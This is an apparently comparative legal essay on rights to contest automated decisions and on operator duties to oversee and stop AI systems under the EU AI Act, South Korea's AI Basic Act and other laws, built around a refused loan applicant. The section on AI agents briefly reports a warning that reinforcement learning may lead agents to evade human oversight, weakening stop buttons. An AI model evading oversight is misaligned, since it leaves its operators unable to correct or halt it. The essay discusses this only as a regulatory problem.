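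The wording of the statutes is better evidence, because it often shows exactly which text a drafter worked from. Kenya's procedure of notice, reconsideration and a new decision follows the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 nearly word for word. Morocco's 2009 law repeats the 1978 French rule that bars judges from relying on automated profiles. In Tanzania, a person can require a company not to base significant decisions solely on automated processing, according to CYRILLA's text of the *Personal Data Protection Act*. The Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Rights in relation to automated decision making* describes much the same right. Both resemble section 12 of the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, and the Cayman provision has the same section number.

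Drafters often copied from a country whose legal system resembled their own, and sometimes the text they copied was out of date. Tanzania's 2022 law followed the UK's 1998 act, which the UK had repealed four years earlier. The older text gives people less protection, because the Tanzanian and Cayman provisions only let them opt out of automated decisions, whereas Article 22 is a prohibition. The EU Court of Justice's rulings on credit scores and explanations do not bind courts in any of these countries, although judges may find them persuasive.

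Regional networks also circulated the text. In 2017 the Ibero-American data protection network published standards whose Article 29 is very similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. The standards are not binding, but Eduardo Bertoni of the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights told the Future of Privacy Forum's panel that governments in the region take them into account.

The best explanation for the wording is therefore that drafters copied it, while trade with the EU and the GDPR's prestige probably explain why so many governments were drafting data protection laws. Domestic politics explains many of the differences from the GDPR. Brazil's legislature had required that a human carry out the review, but the president removed the requirement for the sake of business. Colorado's version is enforced by the attorney general, which suggests that it owes more to American consumer protection law.

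### Use and enforcement

There is little evidence that people use the copied rights. Europe has dozens of judgments and regulators' decisions on automated decision-making, but the other laws in the table do not appear to have led to a comparable body of rulings. In one of the clearer examples, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice recognised in 2024 that a driver removed from a ride-hailing platform could ask for a review under Article 20, although it did not order the platform to reinstate the driver.

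Regulators outside Europe do act against companies that make automated decisions, but often for reasons other than those decisions. In 2023 Kenya's Data Commissioner fined the company behind two loan apps for using contact details from third parties to send people threatening messages. Such messages are easier to notice than a violation of rights over automated decisions, since an applicant whom an app refuses without explanation may never suspect that they have any such rights.

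Enforcement also differs. Brazilians can complain to the regulator or to consumer protection bodies, and can go to court individually or as a group, so an organisation can bring a case that would not be worth one applicant's time. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for this work. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies received time to fix a violation. The reports need not include how many people asked for a human review or how often a reviewer changed the decision.

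## What must the operator of an AI system be able to do?

Contest rights take effect only when someone objects to a decision. The operator duties in the EU's AI Act start earlier, when the developer designs the system, and continue for as long as anyone uses it. The Act covers the ability to stop a system, the obligation to stop it and the power to order a stop in separate articles. The dates in the table are for stand-alone high-risk systems such as the bank's loan software.

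| | Capability to stop | Duty to stop | Power to compel a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 14 | 20 and 26 | 79 |
| Who | The developer provides it and the deployer's staff use it | The developer (20) and the deployer (26) | The national regulator |
| Trigger | None, because it must exist whenever the system is in use | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act (20) or presents a risk (26) | A finding that a risky system breaks the Act |
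| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

A bank could have a working stop button without any obligation to press it, or be obliged to stop a system that the developer gave it no proper way to stop.

### Article 14: the capability

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the bank's overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, and to interrupt the system.

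The list covers understanding and control, and Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both in order to intervene. For example, a loan officer can protect an applicant from a wrong score only if the officer notices the error and can change the score.

Overriding and interrupting also differ in scale, because an override changes the result for one applicant, while an interruption affects everyone whose application the system would have processed. Article 14 requires an interrupted system to come to a halt "in a safe state". This is simple for loan software, because applications can wait until staff deal with them. It is harder for software that helps run a gas or electricity network, where an abrupt stop could be more dangerous than letting it continue.

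The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might build in a pause function and instruct the bank to have a second officer check a sample of refusals each week. The Act requires developers to build in measures only "when technically feasible", and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Developers must provide more for systems that are more autonomous and risky. The developer of a simple scoring tool could plausibly argue that the tool needs no dedicated stop button if staff can just stop consulting the score.

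Oversight under Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. But Article 14 does not specify when anyone must use the stop button.

### Article 26: the deployer's duty to suspend

The duty to exercise oversight falls first on the deployer, here the bank. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, the people the bank assigns to oversight must have competence, training, authority and support. An employee who can see the stop button but needs a director's permission to press it probably lacks that authority. The bank can otherwise organise the work as it likes.

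The bank must suspend use when the system presents a risk, even if the risk is not serious and no one has yet been harmed. Article 26 takes its threshold from EU product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The AI Act applies this test to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. One mistaken refusal would probably not meet the threshold, but a pattern of refusals that suggests discrimination against an ethnic group could.

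A separate rule covers serious incidents. Under the European Commission's list of definitions, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The rule does not require the deployer to stop using the system, but an incident will usually also give it reason to suspect a risk, which obliges it to suspend use. The duty to suspend does not arise if the incident happened only because staff ignored the instructions, since that duty concerns systems that are risky when used as instructed.

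Article 26 sets no deadline in hours or days for suspending the system and doesn't specify what the bank must establish before switching it back on. The concession for banks covers monitoring but does not mention suspension, so a bank that learns of a risk would still have to stop using the system.

### Article 20: the developer's duty to correct

A suspension by one bank does not protect the customers of other banks that use the same software, but action by the developer can. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a developer with reason to think that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate".

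Withdrawal prevents a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall applies to systems that deployers already have and includes taking them out of service or disabling their use. If the developer only withdraws the loan software, the bank can keep running its copy.

The words "as appropriate" in Article 20 let the developer choose how to respond, and a software update will often be enough. The developer must act, but it has to stop the system only when nothing milder would solve the problem. Article 26 is stricter because it allows only suspension. The Act's clearest duty to halt a system therefore falls on the deployer, which usually knows much less than the developer about how the system works.

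Article 20 also has a different trigger. It requires corrective action when a system breaks the Act, but a system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. A developer that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the regulator. The article does not expressly require the developer to disable a dangerous system that complies with the Act. Article 82 partly fills this gap by allowing the regulator to demand measures against a high-risk system that complies but still presents a risk.

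### Article 79: the regulator's power

Neither duty is much use if the company disputes that there is a problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take suitable steps.

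This is a shutdown order, and it is much broader than the order that can stop the police from using a biometric search in a single investigation. The authority's powers come from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which it can require a company to destroy a product or otherwise render it "inoperable" (EUR-Lex, 2024). If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, the authority can have online content about the product removed or, ultimately, access to a website restricted.

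The procedure also protects operators. An authority must normally give the operator at least 10 working days to respond before it issues an order. Together with the 15 working days for compliance, that makes up to five weeks in an ordinary case, on top of the time the evaluation takes. In an urgent case, the authority can issue the order first and hear the operator afterwards. Member states may also require their authorities to get a court's approval.

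For some systems the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, gave the Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also covers AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It has the same powers as a national authority, including the power to order a company to make a system inoperable. For each day that a company fails to comply, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. National authorities can ask the Office to step in, but it has up to four months to say whether it will. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models themselves.

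### When the duties apply

The omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14, 20 and 26. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, even longer than the bank's software. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

Article 79 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Regulators therefore gained the power to order a stop sixteen months before the bank will have any duty to stop. Until then, the power is of limited use against the bank's software, because Article 79 lets an authority order a recall only if a system breaks the Act, and the software cannot break requirements that do not yet apply. The power matters more for practices that the Act already bans.

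A less noticed exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, its operators are exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the developer lawfully sells one copy of its loan software in November 2027, it can continue to sell identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

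This exemption gives developers a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. Companies update most software often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption eventually. How soon depends on what regulators consider a significant change.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and China

Of these three countries, Vietnam has the law closest to the EU's. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the development, supply, deployment and use of AI. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) notes that many of the law's terms resemble those of the AI Act, but that the law also differs in many places and leaves vague points for the government to clarify.

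The Vietnamese law includes a general principle that people should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions. After a serious incident, the developer and the supplier must urgently repair, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, who can themselves require a suspension or withdrawal. As in Article 20, stopping the system is one option among several. The deployer must record and report the incident and help resolve it, whereas Article 26 requires a European deployer to suspend use once it has good reason to suspect a risk.

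Vietnam is stricter than the EU about AI systems already in use. Its law took effect on 1 March 2026, and most operators of existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. A Vietnamese bank must therefore make its old loan software comply three months before the EU's rules apply to new software. A European bank's old software may never have to comply if its design stays the same.

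Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, relies more on general principles. It includes responsibility and human control among these principles, and requires owners of AI systems to manage the systems' risks. The principle of human control does not specify who must stop a system or when. The general duty to manage risk may lead a careful owner to switch off a dangerous system, but the owner decides when the danger justifies doing so.

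China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require online services to set up mechanisms for "manual intervention" so that they can control what people see. The requirement appears in an article about promoting "mainstream" values on home pages and lists of trending topics, and a service could intervene constantly without making its software any safer. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. This duty covers particular outputs, and the service can continue to run. Regulators can order the service itself suspended as a penalty if a company refuses to correct violations or commits serious ones.

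South Korea also imposes oversight duties on operators, and combines them with a right to an explanation.

### Why AI agents strain these duties

All these duties depend on someone having time to notice a problem and act. That is realistic for the loan system, since the bank can reverse a mistaken refusal the next day. It is less realistic for AI agents, which plan a task, use outside tools such as email or payment software, and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents change things outside themselves by sending messages, moving money and altering databases.

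Suppose a company's accounting agent misreads a batch of invoices and starts paying them. The agent may make two hundred payments before an employee looks at the log. The stop button prevents further payments but does not recover the earlier ones. Article 14 also requires that overseers can "reverse" an output, but the company may be unable to get its money back from a fraudster, and if an agent sends a confidential email, nobody can undo the recipient's having read it. Even halting "in a safe state" is difficult halfway through a task, when the agent may have paid some suppliers but not yet recorded the payments.

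The accounting agent may not be subject to Article 14. The Act classifies systems mainly by area of use, not by whether people can undo their actions. In the survey by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. An agent that writes and deploys software is also not high-risk by default, although its mistakes could bring down a company's website. Neither the capability in Article 14 nor the duties in Articles 20 and 26 apply to such agents.

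Agents that do count as high-risk may behave differently over time as they accumulate memory and adjust their plans, so an overseer's knowledge of their limits becomes outdated. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has changed. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for achieving its goals, may lead an agent to evade oversight. A stop button would be less dependable for such an agent, even though the need for it would be greater.

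Their conclusion about changing behaviour is a strict reading, and regulators have not endorsed it. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, a term the Act does not define. The omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that certification bodies use when applying for approval.

A partial solution is to require a person's approval before any step that is hard to undo and let the agent take other steps alone. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer would be a gate for payments and a switch for everything else. Article 14 arguably supports this already, because it requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Waiting for approval would slow the agent down, and the overseer could start approving steps without checking them. A spending limit set in advance would need less attention, but it would still allow small mistakes.

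Either method works only if the developer knows which steps are hard to undo. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first make a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

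## How does South Korea combine explanation rights with operator duties?

South Korea has both kinds of oversight, but mostly in separate statutes. The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes duties on companies. The Personal Information Protection Act, the country's general data protection law, has let people refuse or question fully automated decisions since March 2024. The AI Basic Act also provides for explanations to people whom AI affects, but whether this makes it a hybrid of the two approaches depends on who owes the explanation and to whom.

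The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. It follows the EU's AI Act in outline, with lighter duties and penalties. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Korean act as the first AI law covering all sectors to come fully into force. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, filled in the details through a binding decree and guidelines that do not bind the courts.

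### The promise of an explanation

Under Article 3, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. A summary from the law school of NYCU, a university in Taiwan, describes the specific duties later in the act as the way to achieve this.

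Article 3 on its own looks like a principle rather than a right that an applicant can enforce. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates its title as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and it is in the general provisions, three chapters before the companies' obligations. It does not specify who must give the explanation, how to request one or when it is due, and the act sets no fine for violating the article. Courts may use Article 3 to interpret the rest of the act, but someone refused a loan who relied on it alone would have no clear way to make the bank reply.

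### Duties for high-impact AI

Most of the act's duties concern high-risk AI, which Korean law calls "high-impact". A system qualifies if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and it is used in an area the act lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the opening articles, gives employment and loan assessments as examples. Under Article 33, companies must check whether a system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm.

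Article 34 requires a company that provides high-impact AI to:

- adopt and run a risk management plan;
- adopt and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as technically feasible;
- adopt and run a plan for protecting users;
- put people in charge of managing and supervising the system;
- keep documents that prove it took these measures.

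Of the act's provisions, the explanation plan comes closest to making Article 3 a duty, but Article 34 does not entitle an applicant to ask why they were refused.

The decree makes the supervision duty more concrete. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies must keep their records for five years and publish, on their website or at their premises, the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise the system. They must also publish the main points of their risk and explanation plans, but may omit trade secrets. The EU's Article 26 requires deployers to assign overseers but not to name them publicly. Publishing names gives outsiders someone to contact and makes it harder for a company to claim supervision that nobody carries out.

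Under the ministry's guidelines, as Park describes them, companies should set standards for when people intervene, give them the means to do so, inspect the system regularly and train staff. The means of intervention include error detection and a kill switch, which is similar to the stop button in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

These details have limited legal force. Article 34 lets the minister publish measures and "recommend" that companies follow them. A company would violate the act if it put nobody in charge of a high-impact system, but probably not if it only failed to give its supervisors a kill switch. Article 34 also does not expressly require anyone to use the switch, whereas Article 26 of the EU AI Act includes a duty to suspend.

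The duty to assess impact is even weaker. Under Article 35, companies must "endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact product will affect people's fundamental rights, including those of vulnerable groups. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also calls this a duty to make efforts, and a company that makes none faces no order or fine. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to assessed products. From 28 February 2027, a separate law will require public bodies that use AI to carry out assessments themselves.

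### Is the bank an operator or a user?

The act places its duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and provide AI and companies that use such AI to provide products or services. "Users" are those who receive the products or services. A bank that screens loans with purchased software seems to be the second kind of operator. In the EU, it would be a deployer with its own duties.

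The ministry reads the act differently. Its guideline classifies a company that uses AI in its own work as a user. If a developer sells loan software to a reseller, which sells it to a bank, the developer and the reseller are operators, the bank is a user, and the loan applicant is only an affected person. The user protection plan in Article 34 therefore protects the bank. Article 31 requires operators to notify users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, so this notice also goes to the bank, which already knows what it bought.

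According to Park, the ministry chose this reading to avoid burdening every industry that uses AI. As a result, duties that suit a deployer, such as monitoring the system in use, fell on developers and resellers that have no contact with applicants and usually cannot intervene in a bank's daily decisions. The supervisor named online would work for the software company, so a refused applicant might find no name on the bank's website.

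Park took part in this dispute. Park advised the ministry against copying the EU and led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the government's amendment plan. But the criticism rests on the guidelines' own definitions, which exclude companies that merely offer the results of AI as a product or service. A loan decision based on a score seems to fit that description. Park argues that a court could reject the ministry's reading, since "AI use business operator" more naturally describes a company like the bank. The guidelines also make this less clear by recommending that companies consider affected persons when they design some user protection plans.

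A bank that builds its own software may fall outside the act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned of this at a seminar in November 2026. Such a bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so is neither kind of operator. If that argument succeeded, the bank would not have to tell applicants that software assessed them. Kang said that the wording leaves room for the argument and that lawmakers should close the gap, but did not claim that in-house systems are exempt.

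### Article 37-2 of the privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Act gives the applicant a much clearer claim against the organisation that made the decision. Article 37-2 covers final decisions that an organisation makes through fully automated processing of personal information. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says people can demand an explanation or a review of any such decision, and can refuse one that significantly affects their rights or duties.

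The right to refuse has wide exceptions. According to the text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, it does not apply where the organisation processes the data on the basis of the person's consent, a legal requirement, or the making or performance of a contract. None of Article 37-2 applies to automatic decisions that administrative authorities make under a separate public law statute. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the article contains no general ban on automated decisions, so a company may make them until somebody objects.

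When someone objects to an automated decision or asks for an explanation, the organisation must respond with a measure such as excluding the person from the automated decision, processing their information again with human involvement, or explaining the decision, according to the legal directory Legal 500. The person therefore does not always get a human reviewer. The organisation must also disclose its criteria and procedures for automated decisions where people can easily find them. This disclosure duty applies even if nobody complains, so the privacy law contains a small operator duty of its own.

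Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era* confirms that the decision must be final and made without human involvement. That wording makes it harder to argue that a score is itself a decision when a lender relies on it heavily, as the EU's Court of Justice held in SCHUFA.

### A refused loan under Korean law

The loan example may also fall under a third statute, the Credit Information Act. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, Article 36-2 of that act takes precedence over Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act when a company evaluates someone's credit by computer without involving its employees.

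| | AI Basic Act | Privacy law, Article 37-2 | Credit Information Act, Article 36-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | High-impact uses, including some loan reviews | Fully automated decisions | Credit evaluations without employees' involvement |
| What can the applicant demand? | Nothing clearly enforceable | An explanation or review, and sometimes refusal | The result, main criteria and data used, then correction and recalculation |
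| Who must act? | The software's developer and reseller, on the ministry's reading | The organisation that made the decision | The lender or credit agency |
| Must a human look again? | No | Not always | Not expressly |

Suppose the bank's software refuses an application with nobody involved. Under the Credit Information Act, the applicant can ask whether the evaluation was automated, what the result was, and which main criteria and data produced it. If the file lists a debt they repaid years ago, they can have the record corrected and ask for a new calculation. They can also submit information in their favour. The statute does not expressly require a person to do the recalculation, so the right to a new calculation, like Brazil's right to a review, mainly helps applicants whose files contain mistakes.

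Article 37-2 mentions human involvement, but a loan applicant will find it hard to use. The bank can reply that the credit statute applies instead. Even if the applicant could still invoke the privacy law's right to refuse, the bank would normally be relying on the applicant's consent or on steps towards a contract, and both are exceptions to that right.

Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, considers the file and refuses the loan. The applicant loses the rights in both the privacy law and the credit statute, because an employee took part. The AI Basic Act may still apply, since the ministry's guideline treats some loan reviews that AI significantly influences as high-impact. The test for these cases depends on how far the score shaped the outcome, and 김 reports that Kang thinks it needs to be clearer. Even if the review qualifies, the ministry reads the Act as imposing duties on the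 developer and reseller, and the applicant still cannot demand reasons from the bank. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act could help such an applicant.

None of the three statutes entitles the applicant to a different answer or lets them have the software suspended. Compensation is also uncertain. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the same seminar that the AI Basic Act does not deal adequately with remedies, and that lawmakers should work out how existing liability rules and insurance would apply.

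"Hybrid" therefore describes Korean law as a whole, but it somewhat overstates the role of explanation in the AI Basic Act, which opens with an explanation principle but is otherwise a law about operator duties. Explanation rights and operator duties could support each other in practice. A developer's explanation plan should give the bank the information it needs to answer a request under the credit statute, but Article 34 does not require the bank to pass that information on. Different authorities also oversee the rights and the duties, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* identifies coordination between the science ministry and the privacy regulator as a challenge.

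### The safety duty above the compute threshold

Article 32 sets a separate duty for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The decree sets the threshold at a cumulative total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training. The duty applies only if the system also uses state-of-the-art AI technology and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

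The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. Article 32 gives individuals no rights and does not expressly require the company to suspend or switch off the system, although a serious incident might make that necessary.

In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is a little surprising, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated the training compute of Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. Park, who cites both figures, calls such estimates speculative. Either the government doubted them or it thought the models failed one of the other two conditions. If the latter,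 the compute threshold matters less than the ministry's judgement about risk.

The decree covers AI systems in general, not only general-purpose models. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system could fall under both Article 32 and the high-impact rules. Park adds that the guidelines do not settle whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact rules. If a bank adapts a company's general-purpose model to assess loans, the company therefore cannot be sure whether Article 34 applies to it.

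### Orders, fines and the grace period

The ministry can investigate a company and, under Article 40, order it to take the measures needed to stop or correct a violation. The order concerns the violation, although commentators often call it a "suspension or corrective order", which may suggest a general power to switch systems off. If a developer has put nobody in charge of its loan software, the ministry can tell it to appoint someone, and could plausibly require it to stop supplying the software until it does. If the developer has met all its duties but the software still treats an ethnic group unfairly, Article 40, unlike Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, offers no obvious basis for a halt.

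The Korean power is thus a limited form of shutdown order. On the ministry's reading of "operator", it applies to the developer rather than to the bank that runs the software.

IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to give users advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and ignoring a ministry order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and breaking these duties carries no criminal penalties. A company that neglects risk management or human supervision therefore risks a fine only if it also disobeys an order to fix the problem. For a large bank or AI developer, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

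Even these powers are largely suspended for now. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports a grace period for fines of at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. During that period, the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the country. A discriminatory loan system might qualify as a human rights violation, but a single unexplained loan refusal almost certainly would not.

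### Too little regulation or too much?

During the consultation on the AI Basic Act's draft decree in late 2025, civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives warned that it would harm competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). In a 2025 report, the international civil society network APC and the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet object that the act bans no uses of AI, defines high-impact AI narrowly, sets weak penalties and gives affected people inadequate remedies.

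The government's own statements support much of this criticism. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses of AI other than highly automated cars currently counted as high-impact. The decree also exempts these cars, digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors. No model was thought to meet the Article 32 criteria either, so the rules most companies encountered in the first year were those on disclosing AI and labelling its output.

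Companies' complaints about uncertainty are stronger than their complaints about the weight of the duties. The US trade group CCIA (2025) complained that the draft decree left the roles of developers and deployers unclear. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, criticised the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation", and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the best example. Even a company that has no duties under the act must first work out whether it is an operator and whether its system is covered. Six months after the act took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) found that industry was still unsure what counted as high-impact.

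The government has accepted part of both complaints. In an action plan completed in February 2026, the presidential council on AI strategy told the ministry to amend the act so that it protects "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. If the amendment makes banks responsible to their applicants, the hybrid label will fit much better. Park supports the change of wording but would remove most duties at the deployment stage, including real-time human oversight, and leave them to the laws of each sector. The AI Basic Act would then recognize applicants as affected persons, but they would still depend on credit law for an answer.

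Legislators proposed nine amendment bills of their own between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, which the sponsors say current law does not adequately cover. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. A third would classify AI that significantly affects decisions about workers' jobs and tasks as high-impact. All nine were still before the National Assembly in early August.

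## Does either kind of oversight protect people in practice?

The laws described so far protect people only if someone who checks an AI system's output can tell when it is wrong and is willing to act. A refused loan applicant needs such a person to review the decision afterwards, and the bank needs one to monitor the software while it runs. Many experiments have tested how well people do this, and most of the results are discouraging.

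### The case for contest rights

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, that American proposals mainly relied on at the time. They base their case on due process, the legal tradition that entitles people to a hearing when an authority makes a serious decision about them.

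Part of the case for a hearing is that it treats the applicant with dignity, as a person with something to say. A hearing can also correct errors. The applicant may know that a missed payment on file belongs to someone with the same name, which the bank cannot see from its own records. People also tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a chance to argue against it, which gives the decision legitimacy.

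Oversight does not always provide these benefits together. A reviewer who listens courteously to every applicant but never changes a decision may make the bank's process seem legitimate without correcting any errors.

Much therefore depends on how a legislature designs the right. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains that Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that spell out the procedure from laws that declare a right and leave the details to others. Article 22 of the GDPR mostly just declares the right. The Fair Credit Billing Act, a US law on credit card charges and one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must normally settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount until then. The last rule probably does the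 most to make the right useful, because delay costs the company money. A lender has no such incentive to act quickly when an applicant contests a loan refusal, because delay hurts only the applicant.

### The burden on the applicant

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people have too little time, money and expertise to use their rights over algorithmic decisions. They were writing mainly about the right to an explanation, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right looks like a remedy but gives people little they can use. Contesting a decision takes even more work, because the person has to find out that software was involved, obtain the reasons, spot the mistake and persuade a reviewer.

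The people who complain may not be those with the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* discusses a hypothetical algorithm that grades students. If wealthy parents file most of the appeals, including appeals against low grades that were correct, human reviewers may mistakenly raise some of those grades and leave more wrong grades than there were before the appeals.

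A legislature can reduce the work a person must do to contest a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to prove that a decision was fair and lawful, instead of the person having to prove that it was not. The GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf.

### Would a human decide better?

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that human decisions are better than automated ones. For tasks that both people and software can do, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, Huq concludes that machine learning often makes fewer errors overall. In one estimate from US domestic violence cases, following a model's forecasts instead of judges' decisions would have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. Huq acknowledges that critics dispute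 whether anyone can predict individual violence. Models can make more errors about some ethnic groups than others, but so can people, and Huq points out that returning to human decisions may keep that inequality and increase the number of errors.

Huq is equally sceptical of the argument that human decisions protect dignity. A benefits claimant may have to discuss personal failings with a powerful official they have never met, who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them, and some people would rather deal with software.

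However, a model that makes fewer errors than people on average can still be wrong about someone whose file contains another person's records. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result. That person just had to check whether the record was Taylor's, which did not require predicting better than the machine.

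Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software would have to avoid relying on flawed training data and meet its industry's usual performance standards. This proposal directs attention to the system as a whole, but somebody still has to bring the claim. Proving that a model is badly calibrated also takes far more data and expertise than proving that a debt belongs to someone else.

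Huq also thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals, each vulnerable to pressure from a company or the state, will use such a right to correct the imbalance of power. Huq takes half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice as evidence that a determined state finds other ways to get what it wants.

### The case for operator duties

Operator duties avoid several of these problems. A developer can find a fault before the software refuses anyone, and one correction protects every later applicant, including those who would never have complained. The operator also has data that no applicant has. A bank can compare a few thousand files and discover that it refuses people of one ethnic group twice as often as others with the same income, which someone refused a loan cannot tell.

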